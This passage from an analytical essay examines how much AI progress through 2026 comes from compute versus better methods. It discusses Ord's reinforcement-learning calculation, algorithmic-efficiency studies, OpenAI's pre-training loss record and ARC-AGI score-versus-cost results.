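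He later clarified that he did not expect progress to stall. According to The Decoder (2025), he said that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. This claim is easier to defend than his remark about petering out, but harder to test because he hasn't said what is missing. He also has a commercial interest in the claim, since his company's selling point is that it knows where to look.

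Sutskever also admitted that scaling and research can be hard to tell apart. When Patel asked what companies were scaling now, Sutskever said they had moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning, but that he "wouldn't even call it scaling". He thought the useful question was whether they could find a more productive way to use their compute. GPT-5 fits this description because OpenAI changed how it used its compute and got a better model from a smaller training run.

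Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that AGI needs transformers, scaled-up pre-training and reasoning, all of which already exist. If he is right, a large training run is a direct step towards AGI, whereas in Sutskever's view the same run makes a better product but leaves the main problem unsolved.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

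Critics of scaling often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students (AAAI, 2025). Most (67%) were mainly affiliated with academia, and only 19% worked in corporate research, although companies train nearly all of the largest models. Just over half came from North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% may well be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

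The survey's wording also affects how its results can be interpreted. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so a respondent who picked "unlikely" was rejecting a broad claim. But the question was only about scaling these approaches up, so someone who expected AGI within five years from today's methods plus one new idea could have given the same answer. It is also unclear which approaches counted as current. The panel behind the survey worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, as the first reasoning models were appearing, and some respondents may not have had them in mind.

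The survey is decent evidence that academic AI researchers doubted the simplest version of the scaling argument in early 2025, but weak evidence about whether they were right, since experts who don't train the largest models have no special insight into the results of training them.

### Ord's calculation

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, tried to estimate how far reinforcement learning could go. He started from two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. One chart varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies the compute used for inference, by letting the finished model think for longer.

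Using 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning trend is about half as steep, so Ord reasoned that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 (100 × 100) times the compute. Data from OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, were roughly consistent with this.

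Ord then compared this with pre-training. Earlier estimates suggested that a developer needs about 1,000 times more inference to match a 100-fold increase in training compute, which is the size of a GPT generation. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the equivalent is

```
1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000
```

So a single GPT-sized jump would need about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

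This was not a problem at first, because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total for the whole run by only about 9%. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5, and a millionfold increase is infeasible. Ord concluded that the gains reinforcement learning could provide for little extra compute were nearly exhausted, and that most future gains from compute would have to come from inference. He expected this to slow AI progress and delay AGI.

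Readers objected that xAI's chart had no numbers on it, so it was weak evidence for a claim about the whole industry. They also questioned Ord's premise that pre-training had stalled too, for which GPT-4.5 was the main evidence. Critics had compared the model with earlier GPT generations, but it used perhaps 10 to 15 times GPT-4's compute, not 100 times, so a smaller improvement was to be expected. Ord replied that GPT-4.5 may well have followed the scaling laws, but that a lower loss was no longer bringing the same practical benefits. A model trained on an endless supply of nursery rhymes would also keep getting better at predicting them, without necessarily becoming more useful.

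The most important objection was that researchers might find better methods. One reader cited Khatri and colleagues, who found that some reinforcement learning methods plateau, while a better recipe improves predictably with compute. Another reader answered that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, and that "someone will think of something" isn't a forecast. This is a fair point, but Ord's calculation assumes that methods won't improve, even though companies spend billions of dollars a year trying to improve them.

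The millionfold figure is also very sensitive to its inputs, because the calculation squares one of them. If matching a GPT generation took 300 times more inference, the figure would be 90,000, and if it took 3,000 times more, the figure would be nine million. Even a 90,000-fold increase is far more than a developer could manage if it already uses half its training compute for reinforcement learning, so Ord's conclusion holds despite the uncertainty, as long as the methods stay the same.

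### How the predictions looked by late 2026

Progress did not slow down. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) reports that this time grew from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and is doubling about every 3.6 months. Ord's forecast of slower progress has therefore done badly so far. The idea that GPT-4.5 was the end of scaling laws has also done badly, since OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen unusually fast since early 2026.

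Ord's emphasis on inference has held up much better. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is roughly a century of work for a single agent, all of it inference. The work was also research in the ordinary sense, although in mathematics rather than AI.

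Sutskever's prediction is harder to judge. Current methods have not petered out, but he gave no date for that, and his 5 to 20 years run from 2030 to 2045. There is some evidence that models generalise worse than people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. A person who understands a question rarely fails when someone rewords it. Still, 86% is far higher than one would expect if models were missing something fundamental in every area, and a model that falters on easy questions can evidently still solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

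Sutton's claim has the best record. Reinforcement learning on language models is a general method that uses a great deal of computation, and its results in mathematics and programming are roughly what one would expect from his essay. Survey respondents who answered "unlikely" because they expected language models to stall were mistaken. But it's too early to say whether the 76% were right, because the question was whether scaling alone would produce AGI, and nobody has tried that. Since 2024, developers have changed their methods and increased their compute at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the GPT series how much each contributed to the improvement.

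## How much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of compute and methods by comparing hundreds of models from many developers and by retraining small models with old and new methods. Anyone who treats infrastructure spending as a measure of progress towards AGI assumes that most of that progress comes from compute, and these studies test that assumption.

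### Effective compute

The usual approach is to express better methods as compute saved. A method that gives the same result with a third of the operations makes training three times as efficient. Effective compute combines this with the growth of compute itself:

```
effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since a base year
```

If a developer uses 10 times as much compute and its methods are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of 30. The new model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods and 30 times the compute.

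Dividing the credit for that 30 is awkward because the two factors multiply. Without the extra compute the gain would have been only 3, so compute seems to account for 27 of the 30. Without the better methods it would have been 10, so methods seem to account for 20, and the two claims add up to 47. Logarithms avoid this by turning multiplication into addition:

```
compute: log 10 / log 30 = 1.000 / 1.477 ≈ 68%
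methods: log 3  / log 30 = 0.477 / 1.477 ≈ 32%
```

A log share doesn't measure how much money a gain saves or how important it is. The threefold efficiency gain has a log share of only 32%, but without it, a training run that costs $100 million would cost the developer $200 million more.

Researchers usually count only the operations in each model's own training run and leave out those in the experiments behind its methods. The example will show that giving these experiments some of the credit greatly changes the shares of progress attributed to compute and to better methods.

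### An estimate from 231 models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published or measured losses on standard collections of text, mostly from Wikipedia. Then they took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let every parameter and every training token become more valuable each year:

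```
effective parameters = N × e^(a × years since the base year)
effective tokens     = D × e^(b × years since the base year)
```

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and tokens, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement in methods. Ho and colleagues estimated these rates by finding the values that best matched the models' losses. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit.

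In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this suggests that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grew about 22 billion-fold, and physical compute accounted for 58% of that growth on a log scale.

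The confidence interval covers very different outcomes because differences in the halving time compound. Over ten years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives an efficiency gain of about 340 times, and one of 4.5 months gives about 100 million times. Compute's share would be 70% in the slow case and 43% in the fast one, so we can't tell from the data whether compute contributed more than half.

Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, which average how much each factor adds to the predicted improvement over all the orders in which the factors could be introduced. By this method, compute supplied 60–95% of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared. It supplied about 81% between a 2012 network and GPT-3, and about 93% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. These percentages differ from the 58% partly because they divide the improvement in prediction, not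 the growth in effective compute.

Developers adopted better methods and larger budgets in the same years, so whatever formula is used, it is hard to tell statistically which of the two improved the models. Ho and colleagues also note that they never directly observed a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, and that some methods may work much better at one scale than at another.

Efficiency gains can also understate the progress that comes from better methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell 44-fold in seven years. But the paper says this figure might be a strong underestimate, because it leaves out the work that first made such a capability possible. Older methods might need an astronomical amount of compute to match a brand-new capability, which would make the efficiency gain astronomical too.

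### Methods that pay off only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the gains from the separate changes predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9. Adding published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better data, brought the total gain to about 76-fold.

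They found most of the missing gain when they trained both designs at several sizes. To reach an easy target loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but for a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Their fitted curves show why. With C as training compute:

```
transformer: loss above the minimum = 86.2 × C^-0.093
LSTM:        loss above the minimum = 39.7 × C^-0.067
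```

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 10^0.39, or 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to a typical large training run of 2023. At that scale, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient. Correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, contributed another factor of 3.7, and all other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a log scale.

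This is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations to train, about 65,000 times fewer than the 2023 run. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the estimate of 22,000 from 231 models, so the experiments don't refute it. They are better evidence about small training runs, where the efficiency gain was under 100.

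Together with the growth of compute, these results divide progress into three parts. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, and they put the average efficiency gain at 2.1-fold a year.

| Source of growth in effective compute, 2012–2023 | Log share |
|---|---|
| More compute | 66% |
| Methods that pay off more at larger scale | 30% |
| Methods that help equally at any scale | 4% |

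The 30% can't be credited to compute or better methods alone, because it required both the transformer and the compute to take advantage of it. Compute's share therefore ranges from 66%, if none of the 30% is credited to it, to 96%, if all of it is.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence. Researchers usually treat capability as the quality of methods, A, multiplied by training compute, T. Suppose instead that

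```
capability = min(A, T) × T
```

When methods (A) are at 100 and compute (T) is at 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to benefit from better methods. Doubling T quadruples capability. Someone who assumed the usual formula would conclude that methods had become twice as good, even though only compute had changed.

The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, cutting off the supply of new chips might not stop progress in methods, since researchers would have more reason to look for ones that work at a fixed scale.

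Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. The efficiency of these same models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout.

AI companies probably compare their new methods with last year's, not with an LSTM. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so effective compute has grown tenfold. But at the 2025 scale, the 2026 methods would be only 2.5 times as efficient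 as the old ones, compared with about 3.3 times at the 2026 scale.

```
more compute:                   3.0   → 48% of the log gain
better methods at fixed scale:  2.5   → 40%
better methods at larger scale: 1.33  → 12%
total: 3.0 × 2.5 × 1.33 ≈ 10
```

The disputed part is only 12%, compared with 30% for the period since 2012. It is smaller because compute grew threefold between the two models. Davidson argues on similar grounds that dependence on scale inflates companies' own estimates only slightly. Companies could check this by testing their new methods at last year's scale and publishing the results.

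### Estimates from 2026

Newer estimates disagree even more. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute. Over the period it covers, compute grew by a factor of almost 5,000, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. On a log scale, compute accounts for 81% of the progress. But developers also have private methods, and the paper found differences of up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. If a developer's private methods improved 61-fold over the same period, compute would account for only 58% of its progress.

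Below the frontier, the same paper found much larger gains from methods, with the compute needed for modest capabilities falling by as much as 8,000-fold. That figure concerns the capabilities of finished models, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how well tiny models predict text, so their finding that methods help little at small scale doesn't necessarily conflict with it. Small models may also have benefited from training data written by large ones, in which case some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from compute that others used on the large models.

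*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governing advanced AI, cites estimates of efficiency gains that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. On a log scale, compute would account for 59% of the combined growth if efficiency gains were 3-fold, and 28% if they were 60-fold. Published estimates can therefore support either the claim that progress comes mostly from compute or the claim that it comes mostly from better methods.

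Falling prices are a poor measure of how much progress comes from better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the price of a fixed level of capability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Those declines also reflect better chips, pricing decisions and developers' choice to spend more on training so that a model is cheaper to run. Once the paper adjusts for hardware, the part of the decline due to methods is close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for pre-training.

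Most studies count better data as an improvement in methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the results on ten fairly easy tests, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. At 10^19 operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Part of the gain credited to "algorithms" may therefore have come from collecting and filtering text. The gains from better data could be smaller in large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

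### Giving experiments some of the credit

Dividing progress between compute and methods overlooks that researchers find most methods by running experiments, which use a lot of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to correct earlier advice on model size. In 2024, about nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute went to work other than final training runs.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of progress in methods as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 and R&D compute to the power 0.45. These exponents are assumptions, but they show how much the split of credit between compute and methods could change. In the example with 10 times the compute and 3 times the efficiency, experiment compute could get 45% of the credit for the efficiency gain, in line with its exponent.

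Another option is to estimate what the developer would have lost with less experiment compute. With a tenth as much, methods would have progressed 10^-0.45, or 35%, as fast. Efficiency would have improved by a factor of 3^0.35, or about 1.5, instead of 3, so about 65% of the log gain from methods depended on having ten times as much experiment compute.

| Credit to experiment compute for the better methods | Training run | Experiment compute | Researchers | All compute |
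|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 0% | 32% | 68% |
| 45%, from its exponent | 68% | 15% | 18% | 82% |
| 65%, from the loss with a tenth of it | 68% | 21% | 11% | 89% |

The last row is unfair to the researchers. With a tenth of the research labour, progress would have been 28% as fast (10^-0.55), so by the same test researchers deserve 72% of the credit for methods. The two shares add up to 137% because researchers and experiments each need the other. Logarithms solved this problem for effective compute, but they don't solve it here.

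Researchers could also claim part of the training run's 68%. Patel and Han argue that better model designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. Training at scale tends to break down, for example because calculations become unstable or memory runs out, and much research consists of fixing such problems. An efficiency figure measured on small models includes none of this benefit.

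METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

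Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then under the formula above labour accounts for only 55% of the resulting speed-up. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. But the incentive alone doesn't prove that Anthropic increased its experiment compute that much, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

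Under the use-based view, how the table divides credit between researchers and experiment compute doesn't change how much counts as research, because both count. In every row, research supplies 32% of the log gain, plus the training run's 68% if that run is itself an experiment. Only the input-only view excludes the 15% or 21% credited to experiment compute, which is strange because that compute is used to test ideas.

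### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pre-training loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. After pre-training, each model was tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had held back from training. Pachocki argued that AI developers should use pre-training loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

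The chart's term "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 90% would score 0.11.

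In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

An ordinary scaling law predicts the opposite. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. Under such a law, for loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, effective compute must have grown at least 7.1 times as fast on a log scale:

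| Growth in effective compute before 2026 | Growth needed since |
|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 2^7.1 ≈ 140-fold a year |
| 5-fold a year | 5^7.1 ≈ 92,000-fold a year |

Growth of 92,000-fold a year isn't credible. Either OpenAI's base models had been gaining effective compute very slowly, or its new methods follow a different scaling law, just as transformers scaled differently from LSTMs.

There is good evidence that growth was slow before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. During that time OpenAI improved its products mainly through reinforcement learning, so the slow growth reflects what OpenAI chose to build as well as what it could build.

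gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a reply to METR on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation along these lines. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and also use a stock of chips that its earlier base models hadn't needed. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat.

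If gw is right, loss fell quickly in 2026 partly because of chips and ideas from earlier years, so that year's construction and research don't fully explain the drop. The timing also wouldn't require a sudden jump in spending, because a company could quadruple the compute for its final training runs by raising their share of its R&D compute from a tenth to four-tenths, without buying any chips. But stored-up progress would run out, whereas faster research, perhaps with help from AI, could continue, so a few more models should help to distinguish the two explanations.

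The published record plots loss against time, so it can't show how much progress came from compute and how much from methods. Separating the two requires the chart Raschka would like to see, with training operations on the horizontal axis instead. Suppose a new model reaches a loss that the old methods would have needed 100 times the compute to reach. If OpenAI used 50 times the compute, methods supplied a factor of 2, or 15% of the gain on a log scale. If it used 5 times the compute, methods supplied a factor of 20, or 65%, but the published record would look the same.

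Some of the acceleration could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, which doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-back data. The chart also may not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. That change came well before the break in 2026, so it can't explain the break directly, but it could distort the earlier slope. Because the test consists of code, a company that trains on more or better code would do well on it without improving as much at predicting other text.

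A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean a sevenfold change in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of general capability show no comparable break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it may not reflect how well the model uses a long chain of reasoning.

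Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, pointed out when publishing the company's loss curve that loss also misses the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in using it to limit AI development. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference it attributes largely to reinforcement learning.

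Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress happens outside pre-training, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good base models, capability rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of downloadable reasoning models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). The result may not apply to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. If it does, loss doesn't capture about half of recent progress, and neither do estimates of compute's share that rely on loss. Better methods don't account for all of that half, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use a great deal of compute.

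## Test scores bought with more compute: the ARC-AGI benchmark

Pre-training loss, capability indexes and most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure how good a model is, but not how much computing it needs to do a task. A developer can often raise a benchmark score by letting the model work for longer, so a record score can come from a better method or just from more spending on computing. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that began in 2019, is useful here because its organisers have required a cost figure alongside each score since late 2024.

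### Intelligence as efficient learning

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling each closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solvers need no language or school knowledge, only ideas people acquire very early in life, such as that a grid can contain separate objects.

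François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, designed the puzzles to go with a theory. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can buy skill by building in knowledge of the task or by training on enough examples of it. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out the weights and averages, the definition is

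```
intelligence = skill × difficulty of generalising
               / (prior knowledge + experience)
```

Generalising is harder the more the test differs from what the system has already seen. Suppose two systems each solve 80% of a set of puzzles. One has seen only the examples in each puzzle, while the other trained on 300,000 similar ones. On this definition, the first is much more intelligent.

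Chollet's formula doesn't include compute. He treats efficient use of computation as an optional extension, so under the formal definition a system that learns a rule from three examples scores the same however many chips it uses. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests and an annual contest, has since gone further in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". This helps to separate better methods from bigger budgets, but price is a less reliable basis for a theory of intelligence than data is, because it also depends on what chips and electricity cost that year.

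### Two scores for OpenAI's o3

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles, at two levels of compute:

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | about $27 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The second o3 run used about 172 times as much compute as the first, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle to solve them. Only the cheaper run qualified for the public leaderboard, which had a cost limit of $10,000.

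The lower score was the more important result. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year, and ARC Prize argued that GPT-4 could not have reached o3's level with any amount of extra compute. It suspected that o3 searched among many possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model to judge them. If so, most of the improvement came from a new method, and the last 12 points came from running it more often. But OpenAI had also trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. Some of the score may therefore have come from what Chollet calls experience.

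The dollar figures are less reliable than they look because o3 had no official price yet. ARC Prize used the prices of related models instead and revised its figures as those prices changed. Willison (2024) recorded a cost of $6,677 for a run on 400 public puzzles in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, published on the day of the announcement. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for the same run, ten times as much. The 172-fold ratio is more reliable because it compares amounts of compute.

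### How the price fell

About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the expensive o3 run for about $12 a puzzle, some 380 times less. Much of the saving came from making fewer attempts in parallel. The comparison probably exaggerates GPT-5.2's advantage, because o3 might have scored nearly as high with 200 attempts as with 1,024, but nobody published that result. By August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had also scored exactly 87.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize lists no cost for it, but a model with 27 billion parameters fits on a single data centre chip.

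Some of this may be skill that developers gave their models through training data, since the puzzle format had been public for almost seven years. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models that solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can apply the same rule to closely related puzzles, which an ordinary score doesn't measure.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but has harder puzzles, and its contest limits computing in advance. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Earlier that year, ARC Prize put the contest budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each. The best score therefore almost quadrupled, while the price per puzzle at most roughly doubled.

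Those prices leave out training. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four Nvidia L4 chips for twelve hours. Frieder built it on an open model from Alibaba's Qwen series with 176 billion parameters, which Alibaba had already paid to train. A low price per puzzle may therefore only mean that more money was spent on training beforehand. A model with just 76 million parameters, which its developers trained from scratch, is a fairer example of low spending. It scored 35.69%, according to Faisal.

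### Reading a plot of score against cost

ARC Prize plots each system's score against its cost per task. Cost is on the horizontal axis, usually on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps to the right multiply it by the same factor. A line joins one model's results at different levels of reasoning effort, showing how its score changes with more computing. The line typically rises and then flattens. Between its two runs, o3 gained about 5 points for every tenfold increase in cost. A new line above or to the left of the old one means that the newer system scores higher at the same cost.

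Imagine that last year's best system scored 60% at $10 a puzzle. This year one company runs the same model 200 times on every puzzle and submits the most common answer. Its system, Heavy, scores 75% at $2,000 a puzzle. Another company finds a better way for a model to represent the grids, and its system, Light, matches last year's 60% at 10 cents a puzzle, a hundredth of the price. Heavy gets the headlines because only Heavy has beaten the record score.

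On the input-only view, Light is the research progress because it came from an idea that worked, whereas Heavy's developers mostly spent more on a known technique. Supporters of this view would not credit Light if its price had fallen only because a cloud provider cut its rates.

The use-based view classifies spending, so it can't be used to rank the two systems. Testing Heavy on 100 puzzles costs $200,000 and testing Light costs $10, and both bills count as research because both pay for experiments. Most of what went into Light's method was the failed attempts that led to it, which the plot leaves out. Anyone who treated research spending as a measure of progress would probably put Heavy far ahead.

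Heavy has a stronger claim to count as research under the scale-as-research view, if nobody knew whether the score would keep rising at that price. ARC Prize credited o3's expensive run with showing that performance on unfamiliar puzzles improves with compute at least up to that level. People would learn much less from a second run of the same kind.

The companies could settle part of this by running Light at $2,000 a puzzle as well. If it scored 85%, its method would be better at both prices, but if it stayed at 62%, the better method would depend on the budget. Algorithmic progress is hard to measure at a single scale for the same reason.

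Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a real system rather like Light, a program without a neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. They say it performs on a par with the top three contest entries of 2025 at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. That comparison is generous to their program, because the contest used hidden puzzles and the winner scored 24%. But when they combined their program with the winner's, the pair reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the cheaper program seems to solve some puzzles that the winner's misses.

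### ARC-AGI-3 and the scores of late 2026

By November 2026 the leading models had almost nothing left to gain on the first two tests. The table combines ARC Prize's results with the standard-setup scores that Faisal reports:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best setup | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
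| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of moves a system makes with the number people needed when they first played the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Trial and error therefore lowers the score, but a system can use any amount of computing to choose each move.

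The best verified score was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in early July. Later that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got much further, with costs that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives for the whole test:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
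| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard setup, Astra's higher scores cost less in total because it used more reasoning on each move but needed fewer moves. By contrast, o3's higher scores cost far more. An expensive high score therefore does not always mean that the developer raised the score by spending more.

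The two columns differ in the software around the model. The standard setup carries forward only the notes Astra selects, while the adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. On games Astra solved with both setups, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already tripled an earlier model's score by changing two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games by having existing models write each game's rules as a program and test it. None of these gains required new chips or a new training run, so anyone who tracks progress by infrastructure spending would miss them.

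### When only ability matters

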